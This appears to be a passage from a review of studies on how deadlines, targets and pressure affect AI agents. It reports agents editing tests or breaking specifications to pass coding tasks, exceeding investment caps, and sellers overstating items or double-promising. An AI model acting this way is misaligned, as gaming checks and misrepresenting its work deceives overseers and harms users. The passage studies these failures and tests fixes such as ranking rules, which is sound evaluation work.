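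Wang and colleagues also counted the 20 agents' purchases in which the seller had overstated the item's condition, listed an item it did not own, or promised the same item to someone else. With targets and deadlines, these rose from 14% to 19% of completed purchases. The share rose by about 10 percentage points in two of the markets but did not rise in the third, where the other 80 agents used GPT-5.5. The seller could be any agent in the market, including one of the 80 without a deadline, so this measure may depend as much on whom the hurried buyers dealt with as on how hurried sellers behaved.

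The experiment can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the sales targets, because the agents received both together. A request for three sales with no time limit might also have produced more deals and more double promises.

Performance targets can lead agents to break rules even without a deadline. Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models on 828 economic decisions, such as setting wages and managing investments, in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. In about a third of the cases, the agent had a performance target and nobody asked it to break a rule. Depending on the model, agents broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of the decisions they made in these cases.

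In one group of cases, an investment agent had a cap on how much of a risky asset it could hold. When the agent was given only a target for returns, two of the eight models exceeded the cap more than 90% of the time. When the user openly asked the agent to exceed the cap, none of the models did. An open request may draw a model's attention to the rule in a way that a target does not. The same could be true of deadlines, so a developer should test an agent with ordinary urgent tasks as well as with requests to ignore a safety limit.

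### What models say and what they do

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did. In their first study, seven models read about workplace dilemmas and chose between an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. The dilemmas came with five levels of pressure: none, time pressure, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown.

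The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas when they answered as themselves. When the researchers asked them to imagine having human impulses, they chose it in 64 of 700, and each step up in pressure raised the odds by 40%. Time pressure was only the first of these steps, so the trend is weak evidence about deadlines in particular.

Ozer and Nti also found a problem with experiments that use repeated messages. They had models make a series of choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later, and used the choices to estimate a discount rate. The rate is higher when a model gives up more future money to get some now. Adding a sentence about being under pressure multiplied the rate by 2.8 if the conversation was new, but by 12.6 if the model had already answered the questions once. The researchers attribute the larger increase to models treating a repeated question as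 a request for a different answer. Sehwag and colleagues sent their agents up to 12 messages, so those agents may also have responded partly to the repetition.

The second study had no time pressure. Five models wrote 20 small programs, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. An agent could pass them all only by editing the tests or by writing code that broke the specification, and the researchers counted either as cheating. They later added two models, and then repeated part of the experiment with clearer instructions.

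| Model | Cheated with the original instructions | Cheated when the specification had priority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 120 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 83 of 120 | 0 of 40 |

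The two Claude models never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of episodes, although it had never chosen a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. A developer who had tested these models only with the written dilemmas would have rated GPT-5.6 as highly as the two Claude models.

In two-thirds of the episodes, the prompt mentioned repeated failure or threatened shutdown. This pressure raised the estimated odds of cheating by 76% among the five original models, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses. A later breakdown covered only the three original models that cheated. These models usually cheated even without pressure, in 68% of episodes, compared with 86% after repeated failure and 67% under a threat of shutdown. Ozer and Nti had not planned this breakdown, so the effect of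 repeated failure needs a new test.

### Why a ranking rule worked and safety prompts did little

The clearer instructions stated that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. They told the agent to leave that test failing and explain the conflict, and described this as an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes with these instructions. Five of the models, which account for 200 of those episodes, had cheated in 88% of the matching episodes with the original instructions. The researchers added this experiment after seeing their main results, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 88% to zero. The true rate may still be above zero, because 40 clean episodes for any one model rule out only a cheating rate above about 7%.

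The ranking settled which of the agent's two conflicting aims came first, which the original instructions had left open. In the Tokyo case, flying was already strictly banned, so repeating the ban would not clarify what the agent should do for a user who could not arrive on time without flying.

Permission to fail may have mattered just as much. A coding agent could leave a test failing and still count its work as acceptable. The agents tested by Sehwag and colleagues could also stop, but they then received a more urgent message. Their instructions explicitly forbade the dangerous tool, yet the models used it in almost half of the scenarios. Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro also edited the test file in 27 episodes despite an instruction not to. A prohibition alone often failed to restrain an agent that had no acceptable way to fall short of the goal.

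The problem in the coding tasks was also easier to fix. Each task had one conflict, which the agents almost always noticed, and the new instructions described exactly what to do about it. Jiang and Tang's agents had to follow many rules over many steps, and a ranking can't help an agent that has forgotten a rule. The two studies also used different models. Leaving a test failing in a small exercise may seem less serious than leaving a traveller five hours late.

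The added instructions combined a ranking, a specific action and permission to fail, so the experiment can't show which were necessary. Testing each separately would be cheap, since the 600 original coding episodes cost about $14. Until that is done, a designer should include all three. For the Tokyo trip, the agent's instructions might be: "The ban on flying takes priority over the arrival time. If no permitted route arrives by 09:00, offer the earliest one and explain the delay. This is an acceptable result."

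Warning agents that they might be caught reduced cheating less reliably. In half of the original episodes, the prompt included a warning that a human auditor would review every file change. With this warning, cheating fell from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3. It hardly changed for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without the warning.

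The contrast between the warning and the ranking is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a penalty with a rule. The warning implied that cheating might have consequences, whereas the ranking specified which requirement to meet. The ranking worked for every model, but the comparison is loose because the warning didn't state a penalty for cheating and the ranking didn't set a limit on the probability of harm.

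### Can an agent tell that it will be late?

An agent can follow a ranking rule without estimating a probability. But to keep its probability of lateness below 10%, or to warn its owner that it will probably miss a deadline, it has to know how much time has passed and forecast how long the remaining work will take.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested pairs of agents that had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job offer. The simulation deducted time for each message at 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this. A typical 93-word message took 37 seconds, so a pair with 240 seconds had time for about six messages. The agents had no clock, but they could have estimated how much time had passed by counting words.

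Agents using GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the time remaining. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so they could evidently negotiate within a limit when they only had to count turns.

The researchers also tried telling the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each action. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal.

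| Model | Limit stated once | Shown the time remaining | Told to track the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

Telling the agents to track the time helped two of the models but not GPT-5-mini, so developers should show an agent the time remaining rather than rely on this instruction. Even with that information, GPT-5.1-chat-latest failed to reach a deal in most negotiations.

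Sehgal and colleagues did not ask the agents to estimate their chance of missing the deadline, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about their forecasts. An agent might estimate the risk correctly and still negotiate too slowly. But an agent that loses track of the time has little basis for an accurate forecast.

In a further test, reminding agents at every turn to act with urgency produced more deals than the countdown did, although the reminder contained no numbers. The agents had no forbidden shortcut in these negotiations, so they could respond safely by accepting an offer sooner. In the Tokyo case, an agent responded to urgency by breaking a rule. Urgent wording may therefore be useful only where every way of hurrying is acceptable, and a plain clock is the more cautious choice elsewhere.

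Even an agent with a clock may not know how long its reasoning will take. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the share of its reasoned answers that arrived on time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An agent would need to know how busy the server was to predict such delays.

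In one study's simulated laboratory, separate software enforces the deadline and automatically rejects the sample if the model's answer is late. This preset response prevents a late model from choosing its own emergency measure, but it can waste good decisions. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the late answers would have been worth about five times as much as the punctual ones. The study did not measure rule-breaking.

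Reasoning can also help an agent judge what it still has time to do. In another test, the prompt included the cutoff and the duration of each action. Without reasoning, Haiku often asked to continue work on a good sample when there was no time for another measurement or adjustment. With reasoning, the loss from these mistakes fell by about three-quarters.

### A direct test of penalties and limits

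None of these experiments compares agents given penalties for lateness and harm with agents given a limit on the probability of harm. A researcher could make this comparison with the three routes to the shelter. One group of agents would read that an agent loses 3 points for arriving late and 10 for damage. A second would read that the probability of damage must stay at or below 2%. A third would read the same limit and a statement that it takes priority over punctuality and that arriving late is acceptable.

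Every agent would see the probabilities for each route before choosing one, so a poor forecast could not cause an error. An agent that followed its instructions would take the shortcut in the first group and the middle route in the other two. Half of each group would receive urgent messages, and the other half would receive the same number of neutral ones. If the urgent messages led more agents in the second group to take the shortcut, the stated limit would not be enough on its own to prevent that effect. The third group would test whether a ranking and permission to be late prevented it.

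The experiment would need about 600 runs in each half of a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 2% to 5%. A later version could hide the probabilities and have the agents estimate them from past drives, which is closer to what a working agent would have to do.
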